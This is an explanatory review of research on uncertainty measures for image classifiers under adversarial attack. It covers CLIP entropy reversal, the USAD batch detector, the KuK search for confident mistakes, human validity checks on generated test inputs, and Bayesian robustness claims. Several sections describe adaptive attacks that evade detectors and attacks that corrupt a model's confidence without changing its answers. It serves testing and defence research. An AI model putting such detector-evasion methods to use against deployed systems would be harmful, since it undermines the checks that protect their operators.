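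### Attacks that make CLIP more certain

In *Calibrating Uncertainty for Zero-Shot Adversarial CLIP*, Lu, Tao and colleagues (2026) attacked CLIP, a much larger model that matches pictures with text, and found the same reversal. To use CLIP as a classifier, a developer writes a sentence for each class, such as "This is a photo of a dog", and CLIP compares the picture with each sentence. A softmax turns the similarities into scores, so the usual entropy formula applies.

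Lu and colleagues attacked CLIP on 16 datasets using PGD, C&W and AutoAttack (a standard combination of strong attacks). The attacks ran for 100 steps and could change each pixel value by at most 1/255. CLIP's average accuracy fell from 64% to below 6%. Its entropy also fell on most of the datasets under all three attacks. A tester who ranked the images from highest to lowest entropy would therefore have put many of these failures near the bottom.

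C&W appears in both this study and Zhang and colleagues', but it has opposite effects on uncertainty in the two. The name of an attack is therefore a poor guide to how certain the network will be of the attack's examples, and a test report also needs to give the attack's settings.

CLIP only partly explains the fall in entropy, which Lu and colleagues describe as a flaw in the model. The longer version of BIM had a similar effect on a 12-layer network in 2017. The network does matter, though, because the effect weakened under the same attack settings when Lu and colleagues fine-tuned CLIP on attacked images, with a penalty for responding to an attacked image differently from the original. This fine-tuning raised average accuracy under AutoAttack to 31% but lowered accuracy on unaltered images from 64% to 54%.

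### Judging a batch of inputs

If entropy can move either way, a detector could look for any unusual change instead of only an increase. Zhou, Tian and colleagues (2026), in *USAD*, do this for batches of inputs. Their method compares a batch $Y$ with a reference set $X$ of clean inputs, using the features from the network's second-to-last layer. One part of the method measures how spread out the features are. Let $\bar{s}(Z)$ be the average similarity between two different inputs in a set $Z$, on a scale where identical features have similarity 1. Then

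$$V(Z) = 1 - \bar{s}(Z) \qquad VD = \big(V(X) - V(Y)\big)^2$$

Suppose the average similarity in the reference set is 0.6. A batch averaging 0.3 is more spread out and has a $VD$ of $(0.4 - 0.7)^2 = 0.09$, while a batch averaging 0.9 is more tightly packed but has the same $VD$. Another part of the method adds random noise to every picture several times and compares how the features respond in the two sets. USAD combines both parts into one number.

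To decide whether that number is too high, the method pools the batch with the reference set, repeatedly shuffles the combined inputs into new groups and recalculates the number each time. It flags the batch if the original value exceeds 95% of the shuffled ones. If the clean inputs in the batch come from the same distribution as the reference set, this limits false alarms to 5%.

On CIFAR-10, USAD flagged every batch of ten adversarial images when PGD changed each pixel value by at most 4/255. An earlier method based on the features' average position flagged 29% of these batches. When the attacker knew the test, USAD flagged 82% of the batches, and the spread measure alone flagged 19%.

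Clean images in the batch make detection harder. When ten of the 50 images in a batch were adversarial, USAD flagged 35% of batches and the spread measure alone flagged 78%. If one input in 1,000 is adversarial, about 95% of batches of 50 will contain none. Zhou and colleagues therefore present the method as a monitor for systems in use, to run alongside detectors that judge single inputs.

USAD detects whether a batch differs from the reference set, not whether the network misclassifies it, which is the more basic limitation for a tester. A batch of foggy photographs could trigger it even if the network classified them all correctly. Zhou and colleagues acknowledge that harmless changes can trigger the test, although in the case they examined, their two measures still separated such batches from adversarial ones. The method can rank the images in a flagged batch by how much each contributed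 to the result, but the 5% guarantee applies only to whole batches.

### Separating the attack from the network

In Zhang and colleagues' experiments, BIM examples had a mean PCS between 0.002 and 0.018 on all four networks, which differ in size by a factor of more than 100 and classify images ranging from digits to photographs. Because the mean varies so little across such different networks, it most likely depends on the attack. Whether entropy rises or falls also seems to depend mainly on the attack, since Feinman and colleagues nearly reversed BIM's effect on dropout variance by running it longer.

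Benign inputs involve no attack, so their scores depend on the network and its task. Their mean PCS was 0.990 on LeNet-5 but 0.788 on MobileNet, which chooses among 1,000 classes. Even if an attack ended exactly at a tie on both networks, more of MobileNet's benign images would be close enough to a tie to cause false alarms. The holes that Smith and Gal found appeared without any attack, so they also come from the network and the way dropout samples its weights.

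Benign VRO varied even more, from 0.054 on NIN to 0.312 on LeNet-5 and 0.337 on MobileNet. The LeNet-5 figure is surprisingly high, because the network classified these digits correctly, with the top class almost always far ahead, yet nearly a third of its dropout runs gave a different answer. LeNet-5 has only 268 units, so switching some off probably does a lot of damage, and VRO then partly measures how severe the dropout is. VRO still separated adversarial digits from benign ones on LeNet-5, because the adversarial ones averaged about 0.7. But the same cut-off does not work for every network. A VRO of 0.35 is close to the benign average on LeNet-5, and it is also the average for the failures that DeepHunter found on NIN using neuron coverage.

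The high VRO of adversarial examples depends on both the attack and the network. The attacks in Zhang and colleagues' study targeted the unaltered network and did not account for dropout, so switching off units could undo their effect. An attacker who expects dropout can include it in the search for adversarial examples.

The PCS and VRO scores of ordinary mistakes depend on the network, its training data and the inputs it receives. Unlike adversarial inputs, these mistakes don't come from an attack that stops close to a tie between classes or far beyond it. To find out whether either measure ranks them highly, a tester has to label a sample of ordinary inputs and check.

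## Generating failures that uncertainty measures miss, and asking people whether they are real

A tester who checks the most uncertain inputs first will reach a network's confident mistakes last, if at all. Liu, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Test Case Prioritization for DNNs via Neural Collapse Instability*, raise this objection to ranking tests by confidence. Zhang and colleagues had already built a tool, KuK (for "to Know the UnKnown"), that searches for such mistakes. It generated inputs that networks got wrong while appearing certain by both PCS and VRO, and several defences against adversarial examples performed badly on them. However, KuK can alter images heavily, and Zhang and colleagues do not report having people check what the altered images show. Studies of other test generators suggest that this check matters, because people often confirm fewer than half of the failures a tool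 reports.

### Four combinations of PCS and VRO

PCS comes from a single run of the network and VRO from many dropout runs, so the two can disagree about the same input. Zhang and colleagues sort inputs into four classes:

| | Low VRO (below 0.4): stable | High VRO (above 0.6): unstable |
|---|---|---|
| High PCS (above 0.7): confident | Typical of benign inputs | Uncommon |
| Low PCS (below 0.3): hesitant | Uncommon | Typical of adversarial inputs |

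The model is typically hesitant on adversarial inputs because the attacks in this study stopped once the label changed. Two further groups count as uncommon because their uncertainty pattern is unusual for their class: benign inputs on which the model is hesitant and unstable, and adversarial inputs on which it is confident and stable. The second group is the most worrying for testers because neither measure flags it.

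Zhang and colleagues based the cut-offs on average scores. For example, the lowest average PCS for benign inputs was 0.788, on MobileNet, so they set the bound for a high PCS at 0.7. But averages don't show how much individual inputs vary. Benign inputs on MobileNet had an average VRO of 0.337, with a standard deviation of about 0.25. If these scores followed a bell-shaped curve, about 40% of these correctly classified photographs would have a VRO above 0.4 and would not count as stable.

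Zhang and colleagues call these inputs "uncommon" because existing tools rarely produce them, but add that they could be widespread in the real world. The claim about existing tools is doubtful for DeepHunter, which alters images at random. The 9,110 failures it generated on NIN using neuron coverage had an average PCS of 0.608 and an average VRO of 0.352. If the scores followed a bell curve, about 39% of these failures would be confident and 58% stable. The two properties tend to occur together, so DeepHunter had probably already found many mistakes that were both confident and stable.

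### How KuK searches

KuK uses a genetic algorithm, which keeps a population of candidate images, scores them and combines the best ones into new candidates. The algorithm needs the network's outputs, with and without dropout, but no gradients. The search starts from a seed, an image that the network classifies correctly.

1. KuK makes a population of 100 images by adding random noise to the seed. No pixel value may differ from the seed's by more than 0.3.
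2. It gives each image a fitness score, which depends on the class of input it is looking for.
3. It draws two random groups from the population, takes the fittest image from each, and swaps randomly chosen pixels between these two (crossover).
4. It adds white noise to the results (mutation) to keep the population varied.
5. It repeats steps 2 to 4 until an image meets the objective, for at most 50 rounds.

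Zhang and colleagues left out rotations and shifts, because swapping pixels between an upright cat and a tilted one could produce an unrecognisable picture.

The fitness score has to change during the search, because the route to a confident mistake passes through uncertainty. Suppose the network gives the seed's class a score of 0.95. While every image in the population still gets the right label, the fitness is

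$$f(x) = -PCS(x)$$

which favours images whose top two classes are closer together. Eventually one image crosses the boundary, with the wrong class at perhaps 0.51 and the right one at 0.48. An attack that stops when the label changes would end here, but KuK reverses direction. Until some PCS exceeds 0.7, the fitness becomes

$$f(x) = A(x) + PCS(x)$$

where $A(x)$ is 1 if the network's label differs from the seed's and 0 otherwise. The new mistake scores 1 + 0.03 = 1.03, so it beats a correctly classified image with a PCS of 0.69, and the search goes on to raise the score of the wrong class. In the last stage, KuK gives priority to images that are both misclassified and above 0.7, and among these prefers a lower VRO.

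To generate a hesitant but stable input, the search first lowers PCS below 0.3 and then lowers VRO. To generate a confident but unstable one, it keeps PCS above 0.7 and raises VRO. These searches can take a lot of computation. With 100 dropout runs per image, scoring 100 images in each of 50 rounds takes up to 505,000 network runs for a single seed.

### Confident, stable and wrong

Zhang and colleagues ran KuK on 200 seeds per network, once for each class of uncommon input. The table shows how many searches succeeded. "Right" means the network gave the altered image the seed's label, and "wrong" means it gave a different label.

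| Uncommon input | LeNet-5 | NIN | ResNet-20 | MobileNet |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hesitant, stable, right | 124 | 176 | 168 | 83 |
| Hesitant, stable, wrong | 18 | 22 | 32 | 5 |
| Confident, unstable, right | 130 | 10 | 11 | 70 |
| Confident, unstable, wrong | 46 | 184 | 181 | 11 |
| Hesitant, unstable, right | 172 | 58 | 67 | 152 |
| Confident, stable, wrong | 1 | 165 | 93 | 74 |

On NIN, the confident, stable mistakes had an average PCS of 0.981, higher than the 0.953 for benign images. Their average VRO was 0.245, so about three quarters of the dropout runs gave the same wrong answer. No cut-off on PCS could catch most of these images without flagging a large share of the benign ones.

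KuK found only one such image for LeNet-5, but this is weak evidence that LeNet-5 makes fewer confident mistakes. Even its correct answers have an average VRO of 0.312, so its wrong answers will rarely have a VRO below 0.4. KuK found another 46 mistakes on LeNet-5 that were confident but unstable, and a tester who relied on PCS would miss those too.

Most of the images with low PCS and low VRO were still classified correctly, and Zhang and colleagues conclude that a low VRO describes benign inputs better than a high PCS does. That may be true, but the search would have found mostly correctly classified images anyway. Each search started from a correctly classified image and lowered its PCS, which becomes low before the image crosses the decision boundary.

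A count of 165 out of 200 means only that, for most of the seeds, a long search found at least one such image within the permitted distance, so none of these counts is a failure rate.

### Defences that judged the inputs wrongly

Zhang and colleagues next tested how well existing defences handle the uncommon inputs. Two of the defences try to detect adversarial inputs from signs of uncertainty. The binary classifier is a second model that works from the network's logits. Mutation-based detection makes many slightly altered copies of the network and flags an input if its label often changes. Feature squeezing simplifies the picture, for example by reducing the number of shades, and compares the network's outputs before and after. Defensive distillation and label smoothing instead train a new network that is meant to be harder to fool. The success rate is the share of all inputs, benign and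 adversarial, that a defence handles correctly, in percent:

| Defence | NIN, common | NIN, uncommon | ResNet-20, common | ResNet-20, uncommon | LeNet-5, common | LeNet-5, uncommon |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Binary classifier | 94.4 | 25.5 | 95.8 | 15.9 | 98.6 | 30.3 |
| Mutation-based detection | 97.5 | 5.5 | 98.5 | 10.1 | 97.0 | 39.0 |
| Feature squeezing | 90.5 | 66.3 | 88.1 | 63.7 | 97.3 | 32.7 |
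| Defensive distillation | 93.0 | 78.6 | 91.3 | 77.3 | 98.5 | 96.3 |
| Label smoothing | 93.6 | 76.2 | 92.1 | 74.8 | 98.1 | 93.4 |

On MobileNet, mutation-based detection fell from 86.5% to 54.9%, while two defences that alter the image before classification lost only about 4 and 9 percentage points. (The paper's introduction wrongly presents the 97.5% and 5.5% for NIN as the shares of uncommon and common inputs that got past the defence.)

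The common and uncommon sets are hard to compare because they contain different proportions of benign and adversarial inputs. The common set had 9,000 of each. The uncommon set had 244 benign and 371 adversarial inputs for NIN, and 426 benign and 65 adversarial inputs for LeNet-5. A detector that flagged every input as adversarial would score 50% on the common set, 60% on NIN's uncommon set and 13% on LeNet-5's.

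But the mixture cannot explain the whole fall on NIN. Mutation-based detection averaged 97.5% over two equal-sized groups of common inputs, so it must have scored at least 95% on each. If it had judged uncommon inputs of each type equally well, it would have scored at least 95% on any mixture of the two. Feature squeezing would have scored at least 81% by the same reasoning. Both scored lower, so they did worse on KuK's inputs, but the combined figures don't show whether they missed attacks or raised false alarms. Zhang and colleagues separate the two types only for LeNet-5, where distillation handled 90.8% of the 65 adversarial inputs correctly and label smoothing 79.9%.

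A more serious problem is that KuK selected its inputs using the same signals that some of the defences use. On NIN's uncommon inputs, a detector that flagged every input with a low PCS would correctly judge only the 22 low-PCS mistakes and the 10 high-PCS, unstable images with the right label. That makes 32 of 615, or 5.2%, close to the 5.5% for mutation-based detection. The same calculation gives 7.8% for ResNet-20, where the actual figure was 10.1%. We would expect any detector that closely follows PCS to fall to about 5%, so the fall mainly confirms that KuK met its objective.

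Zhang and colleagues say accuracy fell because mutation-based detection resembles VRO. But a detector that flagged inputs with a high VRO would have been right about 360 of NIN's 615 inputs, or 59%. Perhaps the small changes to the weights mostly flipped answers that were nearly tied, so the mutation-based detector behaved more like PCS. That would not explain the result for MobileNet, where a PCS detector would have scored 19%, far below the actual 54.9%.

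Distillation and label smoothing did better partly because they replace the network. KuK generated its images using the old weights, and many of those images became common inputs for the new network. *Uncertainty-Guided Testing and Robustness Enhancement for Deep Learning Systems* (Zhang, 2020), a related student project, also investigated whether such inputs can help make networks more robust.

### The size of the permitted change

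KuK's count of mistakes, like the definition of an adversarial example, assumes that the altered image still shows what the seed showed. The limit of 0.3 presumably applies to brightness values between 0 and 1, so each value can change by up to about 76 on a 0–255 scale. Attacks on CIFAR-10 now usually stay within 8/255, or about 0.03, which would make KuK's limit nearly ten times as large.

A limit of 0.3 is common for MNIST, where white strokes stand out from a black background. Recognising a frog on a leaf in a small colour photograph depends on much finer differences. KuK does not have to change pixels by the full limit. Its changes look more like random grain than a drawing of another object, so they are more likely to make a picture unreadable than to make a frog look like a truck. But if nobody can tell what a picture shows, the network's answer is neither right nor wrong, and the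 same problem can affect the images KuK counts as benign.

### Generated digits that people read differently

Riccio and Tonella (2022), in *When and Why Test Generators for Deep Learning Produce Invalid Inputs*, asked people to judge such images. The five tools they tested cover the main ways of altering a picture, although KuK was not among them. DeepXplore and DLFuzz change the pixels. Sinvad and Feature Perturbations change the numbers inside a generative network, which then produces a new picture. DeepJanus represents a digit as curves and bends them.

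Riccio and Tonella call an input valid if a person can confidently give it one of the task's labels. A valid image need not look realistic, since a digitally distorted dog may still be recognisable as a dog. For each of two datasets, MNIST and the house-number dataset SVHN, each tool generated 100 images that the network misclassified, all from seeds showing a 5. In total, 220 people recruited through an online platform took part. Two people judged each image, choosing the digit they saw or answering that there was none. An image counted as valid or invalid only if both agreed.

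The table shows the percentage of agreed images that were valid and the percentage of valid images that people still read as a 5.

| Tool | Valid, MNIST | Still a 5, MNIST | Valid, SVHN | Still a 5, SVHN |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepXplore | 81 | 92 | 77 | 79 |
| DLFuzz | 100 | 99 | 96 | 50 |
| Sinvad | 100 | 58 | 90 | 9 |
| Feature Perturbations | 99 | 54 | 81 | 46 |
| DeepJanus | 100 | 93 | 61 | 9 |

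A count of failures can be misleading, as Sinvad's house numbers show. Nearly all of the images looked like house numbers, and people agreed that 67 of the 100 were valid. But most of the images no longer looked like a 5, so at most about six were confirmed mistakes by the network. For many of the others, the network may have read the new digit correctly.

DLFuzz's result on SVHN is odd, because slight changes to the pixels are unlikely to change what half of the digits look like. House-number pictures are small and blurred and often include part of a neighbouring digit, so some of the seeds may have been hard to read before DLFuzz changed them. Showing people the unaltered seeds as well would have tested this.

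On ImageNet, where the seed images showed pizzas, people still saw a pizza in 83% to 100% of the valid pictures, depending on the tool. These figures are rough because they come from only 20 pictures per tool and a single class.

Like KuK, DeepXplore works on pixels, and it could brighten or darken a picture until it was almost completely white or black. Riccio and Tonella recommend limiting the total distance from the seed. KuK has such a limit, but it must be small enough to keep the picture readable.

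### Searching with image generators

More recent tools search for failures with much better image generators. *Benchmarking Generative AI Models for Deep Learning Test Input Generation* (Maryam, Biagiola et al., 2024) compared three types of generator in the same genetic search. The fitness score is the softmax score of the expected class minus the highest score of any other class. For a correctly classified image this equals the PCS, and it turns negative when the label changes. The search tries to lower this score and returns the best image once any score is below zero. Uncertainty therefore guides the search towards failure, but unlike KuK, the search does not need to continue until the model is confident in its mistake.

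Each generator converts a list of numbers, called a latent vector, into an image. The search alters the vector instead of the pixels, so a small step can change the style, colour or pose of the whole object. With 364 human judges, again two per image, Maryam and colleagues checked the failures from each generator. These are the counts for Stable Diffusion, which forms an image by gradually removing noise under the guidance of a text prompt, with the larger of two step sizes:

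| Task | Failures reported | Valid according to people | Valid and still the expected class |
|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST digits | 87 | 35 | 12 |
| SVHN house numbers | 95 | 22 | 4 |
| CIFAR-10 objects | 87 | 54 | 37 |
| ImageNet teddy bears | 87 | 82 | 46 |
| ImageNet pizzas | 73 | 73 | 63 |

People confirmed 162 of the 429 reported failures, or 38%. The true share may be somewhat higher, because images the two judges disagreed on count as unconfirmed. A more powerful generator doesn't always yield more confirmed failures. On MNIST, Stable Diffusion yielded 12, while two older and simpler types of generator yielded 36 and 42.

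A more aggressive search can report more failures but find fewer real ones. On the house numbers, making the initial step ten times as large raised Stable Diffusion's reported failures from 66 to 95, but confirmed failures fell from 15 to 4. A tester who chose the settings by the number of misclassifications would have wrongly picked the larger step.

Raw failure counts could also make a good network and a poor one look more alike than they are. Riccio and Tonella cite their earlier study, in which generated failures were more likely to be invalid for a good network than for a poor one. This is presumably because a tool has to distort an image more to make a good network fail.

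Prediction confidence may not be the best guide for generating tests. According to Riccio and Tonella, generators that aim to expose artificial faults in a network can reveal more of the real faults in Humbatova and colleagues' taxonomy than generators guided by neuron coverage or prediction confidence. *UAMTERS* (2026) combines artificial faults with uncertainty in a mutation analysis for robots whose software includes neural networks. Mutation analysis uses artificial faults to judge how good a set of tests is, so it does not address how many failures a search can report.

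### Automatic checks of validity

Asking two people about every image soon becomes expensive, so researchers have tried to automate the check. Riccio and Tonella tested two validators, DAIV and SelfOracle, which use autoencoders trained on the network's training data. If the autoencoder reconstructs an image badly, the validator rejects the image as unlike the training data. The validators agreed with people on 78% of the images overall, but tended to make two kinds of mistake.

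The validators rejected readable digits with unfamiliar backgrounds. MNIST digits have a black background, which DeepXplore often made grey. People found 75 of DeepXplore's digits valid, but DAIV rejected 65 of these. On ImageNet, both validators accepted every picture, including some from Sinvad that people saw as meaningless patchworks. These patchworks were made of ordinary textures and edges, which an autoencoder trained on ImageNet can reconstruct well.

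In *DeepNaqqal*, Maryam, Biagiola and colleagues (2026) instead trained a validator on people's judgements. Its verdicts matched people's on 98.0% of held-out MNIST images, 85.9% of SVHN images and 96.1% of ImageNet images, more than any of six alternatives. The language model GPT-5.1, given the image and a written definition of validity, matched people's verdicts on 78.2%, 75.2% and 92.2%.

These figures are less impressive when compared with a program that accepts every image. By Riccio and Tonella's counts, people judged valid about 96% of the MNIST images they agreed on and 81% of the SVHN images, so that program would get the same scores. DeepNaqqal beats it by about two percentage points on MNIST and five on SVHN, and GPT-5.1 does worse than it on both. A tester would rather know what share of the invalid images a validator catches and how many valid ones it rejects.

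None of these validators checks whether the image still shows the expected class. A house number that has changed from a 5 to a 1 is still a valid image and would pass. For Sinvad's house numbers, such changes caused far more false failures than invalid images did, so a person still has to supply the label.

### Inputs with more than one right answer

Sometimes a person cannot settle the label either, because the picture fits two classes. Weiss, García Gómez and Tonella (2022), in *Generating and Detecting True Ambiguity*, call an input $x$ truly ambiguous if more than one class $c$ has a real chance of being correct:

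$$P(c \mid x) > 0 \quad \text{for more than one } c$$

This probability describes the task rather than the network's softmax output. A network may be uncertain about a clear 7 because it was poorly trained. But when half of all readers would call a scrawl a 1 and the other half would call it a 7, high uncertainty is the correct response.

Ordinary test sets contain few ambiguous images. Weiss and colleagues looked through the 300 MNIST test images with the highest entropy and found only 18 that seemed ambiguous. The other 282 were either unreadable or clear digits that the network was unsure about.

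They therefore built a generator, AmbiGuess. For each pair of classes, it trains autoencoders that compress images to two numbers and place the classes in separate clusters, for example around (−3, 0) and (3, 0). The autoencoders decode points between the clusters into images that combine features of both classes. Another part of the model estimates how likely each class is, and the test set includes only images for which the two probabilities differ by at most 0.25, so the more likely class has a probability of at most 0.625. If a test set gave each image one label, drawn according to these probabilities, even a perfect classifier would be marked wrong on at least 37.5% of the images on average.

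Networks trained on both ordinary and ambiguous digits performed much as they should on ambiguous test images. Their top answer was correct for 53% of these images, but the correct class was among their top two answers for 98%. For networks trained only on ordinary digits, these figures fell to 42% and 64%. These networks often misidentified the two digits an image could show, so part of their uncertainty came from the lack of ambiguous images in their training data.

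The evidence that people would find the images ambiguous is weaker. Weiss and colleagues reviewed 300 images per dataset themselves and thought that few of the digits were bad, though one supposed mixture of 0 and 1 was plainly a 0. They concede that in their second dataset, which contains pictures of clothing, most pairs of classes can't be combined realistically. A blend of a shoe and a bag, for example, looks like both but wouldn't appear in a real photograph. They call for a larger experiment with human judges.

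They also tested how well 16 uncertainty measures separate four types of difficult input from ordinary ones. The four types were ambiguous digits, adversarial digits, corrupted digits, and pictures of clothing, which are invalid inputs for a digit classifier. The table shows the AUC-ROC for six of the measures on MNIST.

| Measure | Ambiguous | Adversarial | Corrupted | Invalid |
|---|---|---|---|---|
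| PCS | 0.96 | 0.79 | 0.78 | 0.79 |
| Variation ratio, dropout | 0.79 | 0.69 | 0.65 | 0.72 |
| Mutual information, dropout | 0.87 | 0.78 | 0.81 | 0.83 |
| Surprise adequacy, distance form | 0.48 | 0.93 | 0.87 | 0.98 |
| Surprise adequacy, Mahalanobis form | 0.31 | 0.94 | 0.87 | 0.98 |
| Autoencoder reconstruction error | 0.62 | 0.95 | 0.84 | 1.00 |

PCS was best at finding images on which any classifier would struggle, and clearly weaker on the other three types. The surprise measures had the opposite strengths. The Mahalanobis form usually gave ambiguous digits lower surprise scores than ordinary ones, probably because the training data included similar mixtures. The autoencoder's perfect score also depends on which dataset it was trained on, since it scored 0.49, no better than guessing, when trained on clothing and tested on digits.

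With dropout, mutual information separated ambiguous inputs from ordinary digits with an AUC-ROC of 0.87, although in theory it should be low for ambiguous inputs. So in practice, a high value is not good evidence that more training data would help.

Weiss and colleagues suggest giving ambiguous inputs high priority when looking for misclassifications, but low priority when choosing images to label for retraining. They give the example of a network that detects cancer in ultrasound images. If a patient has a type of implant that is missing from the training data, a specialist can label the image, and the network can learn from it. If the image contains too little information, the useful output is a probability that helps the patient decide on further tests.

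A survey that asks for a single label cannot record this difference. Riccio and Tonella's judges could choose one digit or "not a handwritten digit", but not "a 1 or a 7". If one judge chose 1 and the other 7, the image counted as valid but was left out when calculating how many images had kept their label. KuK's low-PCS images raise the same problem. On NIN, the 176 that were stable and kept the seed's label had an average PCS of only 0.065. Such a low score is a weakness of the network if people can still recognize the pictures easily, but reasonable if the noise has made two classes equally plausible.

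## Experiments with attackers who know the detector

None of the four attacks in Zhang and colleagues' comparison tried to keep PCS high or VRO low, so the results show only how well the two measures detect attacks that weren't designed to evade them. An adaptive attack searches for an input that the network misclassifies and the detector accepts. *Learning to Verify* (2026), a paper on training detectors, warns that a detector can do well against fixed attacks but fail once the attacker's search includes the detector's score.

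### Three levels of knowledge

Carlini and Wagner (2017), in *Adversarial Examples Are Not Easily Detected*, tested ten detectors against attackers with three levels of knowledge:

- A zero-knowledge attacker targets the network without knowing that a detector exists.
- A limited-knowledge attacker knows the type of detector and how the defender trained it, but has neither the trained detector nor the exact training data.
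- A perfect-knowledge attacker also has the detector's parameters.

To simulate limited knowledge, researchers typically gave the attacker one half of the training data and the defender the other. The attacker trained a substitute network, attacked it, and tried the resulting images on the defender's system. This often works because networks trained for the same task tend to share weaknesses.

Six of the ten detectors did much worse against a strong zero-knowledge attack than their designers had believed, and all ten failed against an attacker with perfect knowledge. One detector had worked on MNIST because the pixels at the edge of an MNIST image are almost always black, and ordinary attacks brighten them slightly. On CIFAR-10, whose images lack such a border, it found no difference between attacked and unaltered images.

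### Breaking dropout uncertainty

One of the ten was Feinman and colleagues' dropout measure, which flags an image if the softmax scores vary too much between runs. Against zero-knowledge attackers on MNIST, with 30 runs per image, it caught 96% of the adversarial examples from FGSM and another early attack, with fewer than 1% false alarms. Against the stronger C&W attack, also with zero knowledge, it caught 75% on MNIST and, surprisingly, 95% on CIFAR-10.

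Carlini and Wagner's first adaptive attack combined the network and the detector into a single target. The detector still caught 60% of the examples, which on its own would have made it look moderately secure. But the search had been ineffective because the two parts had mismatched numerical scales. They then looked for changes that fooled many dropout versions of the network at once, and this attack succeeded 98% of the time.

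The detector did make attacks more expensive. Carlini and Wagner measure distortion as the square root of the sum of the squared pixel changes. On MNIST, the average rose from 2.05 without the detector to 3.68 with it. Spread evenly over the image, that is a change per pixel of

$$\frac{3.68}{\sqrt{784}} \approx 0.13$$

on a brightness scale of length 1, up from 0.07. People can almost notice this. On CIFAR-10 the distortion rose about fivefold, to 1.1, but this is only about 0.02 per value, or five of the 255 brightness steps, and remained invisible. Limited knowledge was nearly enough for an attacker. On MNIST, 90% of the examples made against a substitute also worked on the defender's network, and 98% did so with 15% more distortion. Carlini and Wagner nonetheless considered dropout the only one of the ten defences that they had not completely broken.

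The experiments did not test VRO, which Zhang and colleagues studied three years later. But an attack that makes nearly every dropout version of the network give the same wrong answer should bring VRO close to 0, so VRO would probably fail too. PCS is easier to defeat, because the attacker can keep changing the input until the wrong class scores far above the others.

### Are Bayesian networks more robust?

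Dropout is a rough way to average over the plausible sets of weights. A Bayesian neural network, which has a probability distribution over its weights, might average more accurately and resist attacks better. *On the Robustness of Bayesian Neural Networks to Adversarial Attacks* (Bortolussi, Carbone and colleagues, 2022) gives a theoretical reason to expect this.

For example, suppose a border pixel is black (0) in every training image, so the data contain no information about its weight. An ordinary network may keep its random initial weight, say 3, so an attacker who brightens the pixel by 0.1 shifts the next unit's total by 0.3. But for every plausible network with a weight of 3, there is an equally plausible one with a weight of −3, where the shift is −0.3, so the two shifts cancel in the Bayesian average.

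Bortolussi and colleagues prove a general version for infinitely wide networks. Suppose the real data occupy a flat, lower-dimensional part of the space of possible inputs. Let $\nabla_x^{\perp} f$ be the component of the gradient that points out of this part. Its average over the posterior is zero:

$$\mathbb{E}_{\omega \sim p(\omega \mid D)}\big[\nabla_x^{\perp} f(x, \omega)\big] = 0$$

If the network also fits the real data perfectly, FGSM and PGD have no gradient to follow. The proof requires an infinitely wide network and the exact posterior, and it covers only attacks that use gradients. It also assumes that the data occupy a flat part of the space, which real images probably don't, although Bortolussi and colleagues expect the result to hold approximately when that part is curved.

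In their experiments, they drew the Bayesian network's weights using Hamiltonian Monte Carlo (HMC), a slow method that approximates the posterior closely. PGD failed on 86% of MNIST images with the Bayesian network and on 33% with an ordinary one. But on unaltered images, the Bayesian network was 91.4% accurate, compared with 98.4% for the ordinary one.

Pang, Cheng and colleagues (2021), in *Evaluating the Robustness of Bayesian Neural Networks Against Different Types of Attacks*, found an even larger difference on German traffic signs. PGD reduced an ordinary network's accuracy to 2.4%, while six Bayesian networks kept 73% to 79%. But Pang and colleagues made the adversarial images using the ordinary network and tested the Bayesian ones on the same images. A second ordinary network with different starting weights might also have classified many of them correctly, and the study did not test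 one. On satellite images labeled plane or no plane, the Bayesian networks scored 21% to 28% under the same procedure, well below what guessing would achieve.

Feng, Rudner and colleagues (2024), in *Attacking Bayes*, examined the code behind several claims of robustness and found errors that had weakened the attacks. In the code for Bortolussi and colleagues' work and an earlier paper, very large logits caused numerical overflow, which turned many gradients into zeros. The code also applied softmax twice, and it averaged the gradients of the sampled networks instead of taking the gradient of their average prediction. Feng and colleagues give the originally reported accuracy under PGD as 97.0% for HMC and 93.8% for a less computationally demanding approximation. After they corrected the errors, accuracy was 2.2% and 0.1%, respectively. They do not dispute the theorem, but these networks evidently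 do not come close enough to meeting its conditions.

Feng and colleagues also overturned Smith and Gal's evidence that mutual information helps detect attacked photographs of cats and dogs. Smith and Gal's code cropped the noisy control images wrongly, applied softmax twice, and let the images in a test batch affect one another's results. With these errors fixed, neither mutual information nor entropy did better than rejecting images at random.

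### Detection under attack

In Feng and colleagues' own experiments on CIFAR-10, PGD reduced a dropout network's accuracy from 94.1% to 4.2% and an ordinary network's from 93.5% to 4.7%, so dropout gave no protection.

To test detection, they mixed equal numbers of unaltered and attacked images, rejected the most uncertain ones and measured accuracy on the rest. They averaged this accuracy over rejection rates from 0% to 99%. If the network classifies every unaltered image correctly and every attacked image wrongly, a perfect detector has an average of

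$$\int_0^{0.5} \frac{0.5}{1-r}\, dr + 0.5 \approx 85\%$$

where $r$ is the share rejected. Random rejection gives 50%, and rejecting all the unaltered images first gives about 15%. (Feng and colleagues state the extremes as 87.5% and 12.5%, which would be correct if accuracy changed in a straight line.) The last column shows an adaptive attack that first changes the label and then lowers the uncertainty.

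| Network | Random noise instead of an attack | FGSM | PGD | Adaptive attack |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| HMC, MNIST | 99.95% | 86.7% | 63.2% | 60.2% |
| Dropout, MNIST | 99.97% | 83.3% | 24.6% | 27.3% |
| HMC, clothing pictures | 98.8% | 76.2% | 47.7% | 41.3% |
| Dropout, CIFAR-10 | 99.4% | 77.0% | 22.9% | 19.7% |

A researcher who used only FGSM would have concluded that all four detectors work. PGD defeated dropout almost as thoroughly as the adaptive attack, even though PGD does not target uncertainty. This fits the earlier finding that long attacks leave networks confident. HMC on MNIST stayed above 50%, so a closer approximation to the posterior may preserve some ability to detect attacks. That network had only about 100,000 parameters, and Feng and colleagues do not establish how a larger network would perform.

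Their failure prompted work on training as well as testing. *A unified Bayesian framework for adversarial robustness* (2025) trains Bayesian networks on attacked inputs and tests them against attacks that target both accuracy and entropy.

### Corrupting the confidence and keeping the label

An attacker may want to change only the uncertainty. Arce, Naveiro and Ríos Insua (2025), in *Evasion Attacks Against Bayesian Predictive Models*, trained a small Bayesian network on MNIST and also showed it pictures of letters, which should produce high entropy. A distortion of 0.5, by Carlini and Wagner's measure, nearly erased the difference in entropy between digits and letters. Raising the entropy of digits was easier than lowering that of letters. An attacker could therefore cause many false alarms more easily than make unfamiliar inputs look familiar, at least on this network, which has two layers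 of ten neurons each.

*Disrupting Deep Uncertainty Estimation Without Harming Accuracy* (Galil and El-Yaniv, 2021) attacks ImageNet classifiers without changing any of their answers. The method moves correctly classified images closer to the class boundary and misclassified ones further from it, and shrinks any change that would alter the predicted label. As a result, the network becomes more confident in its wrong answers than in its right ones.

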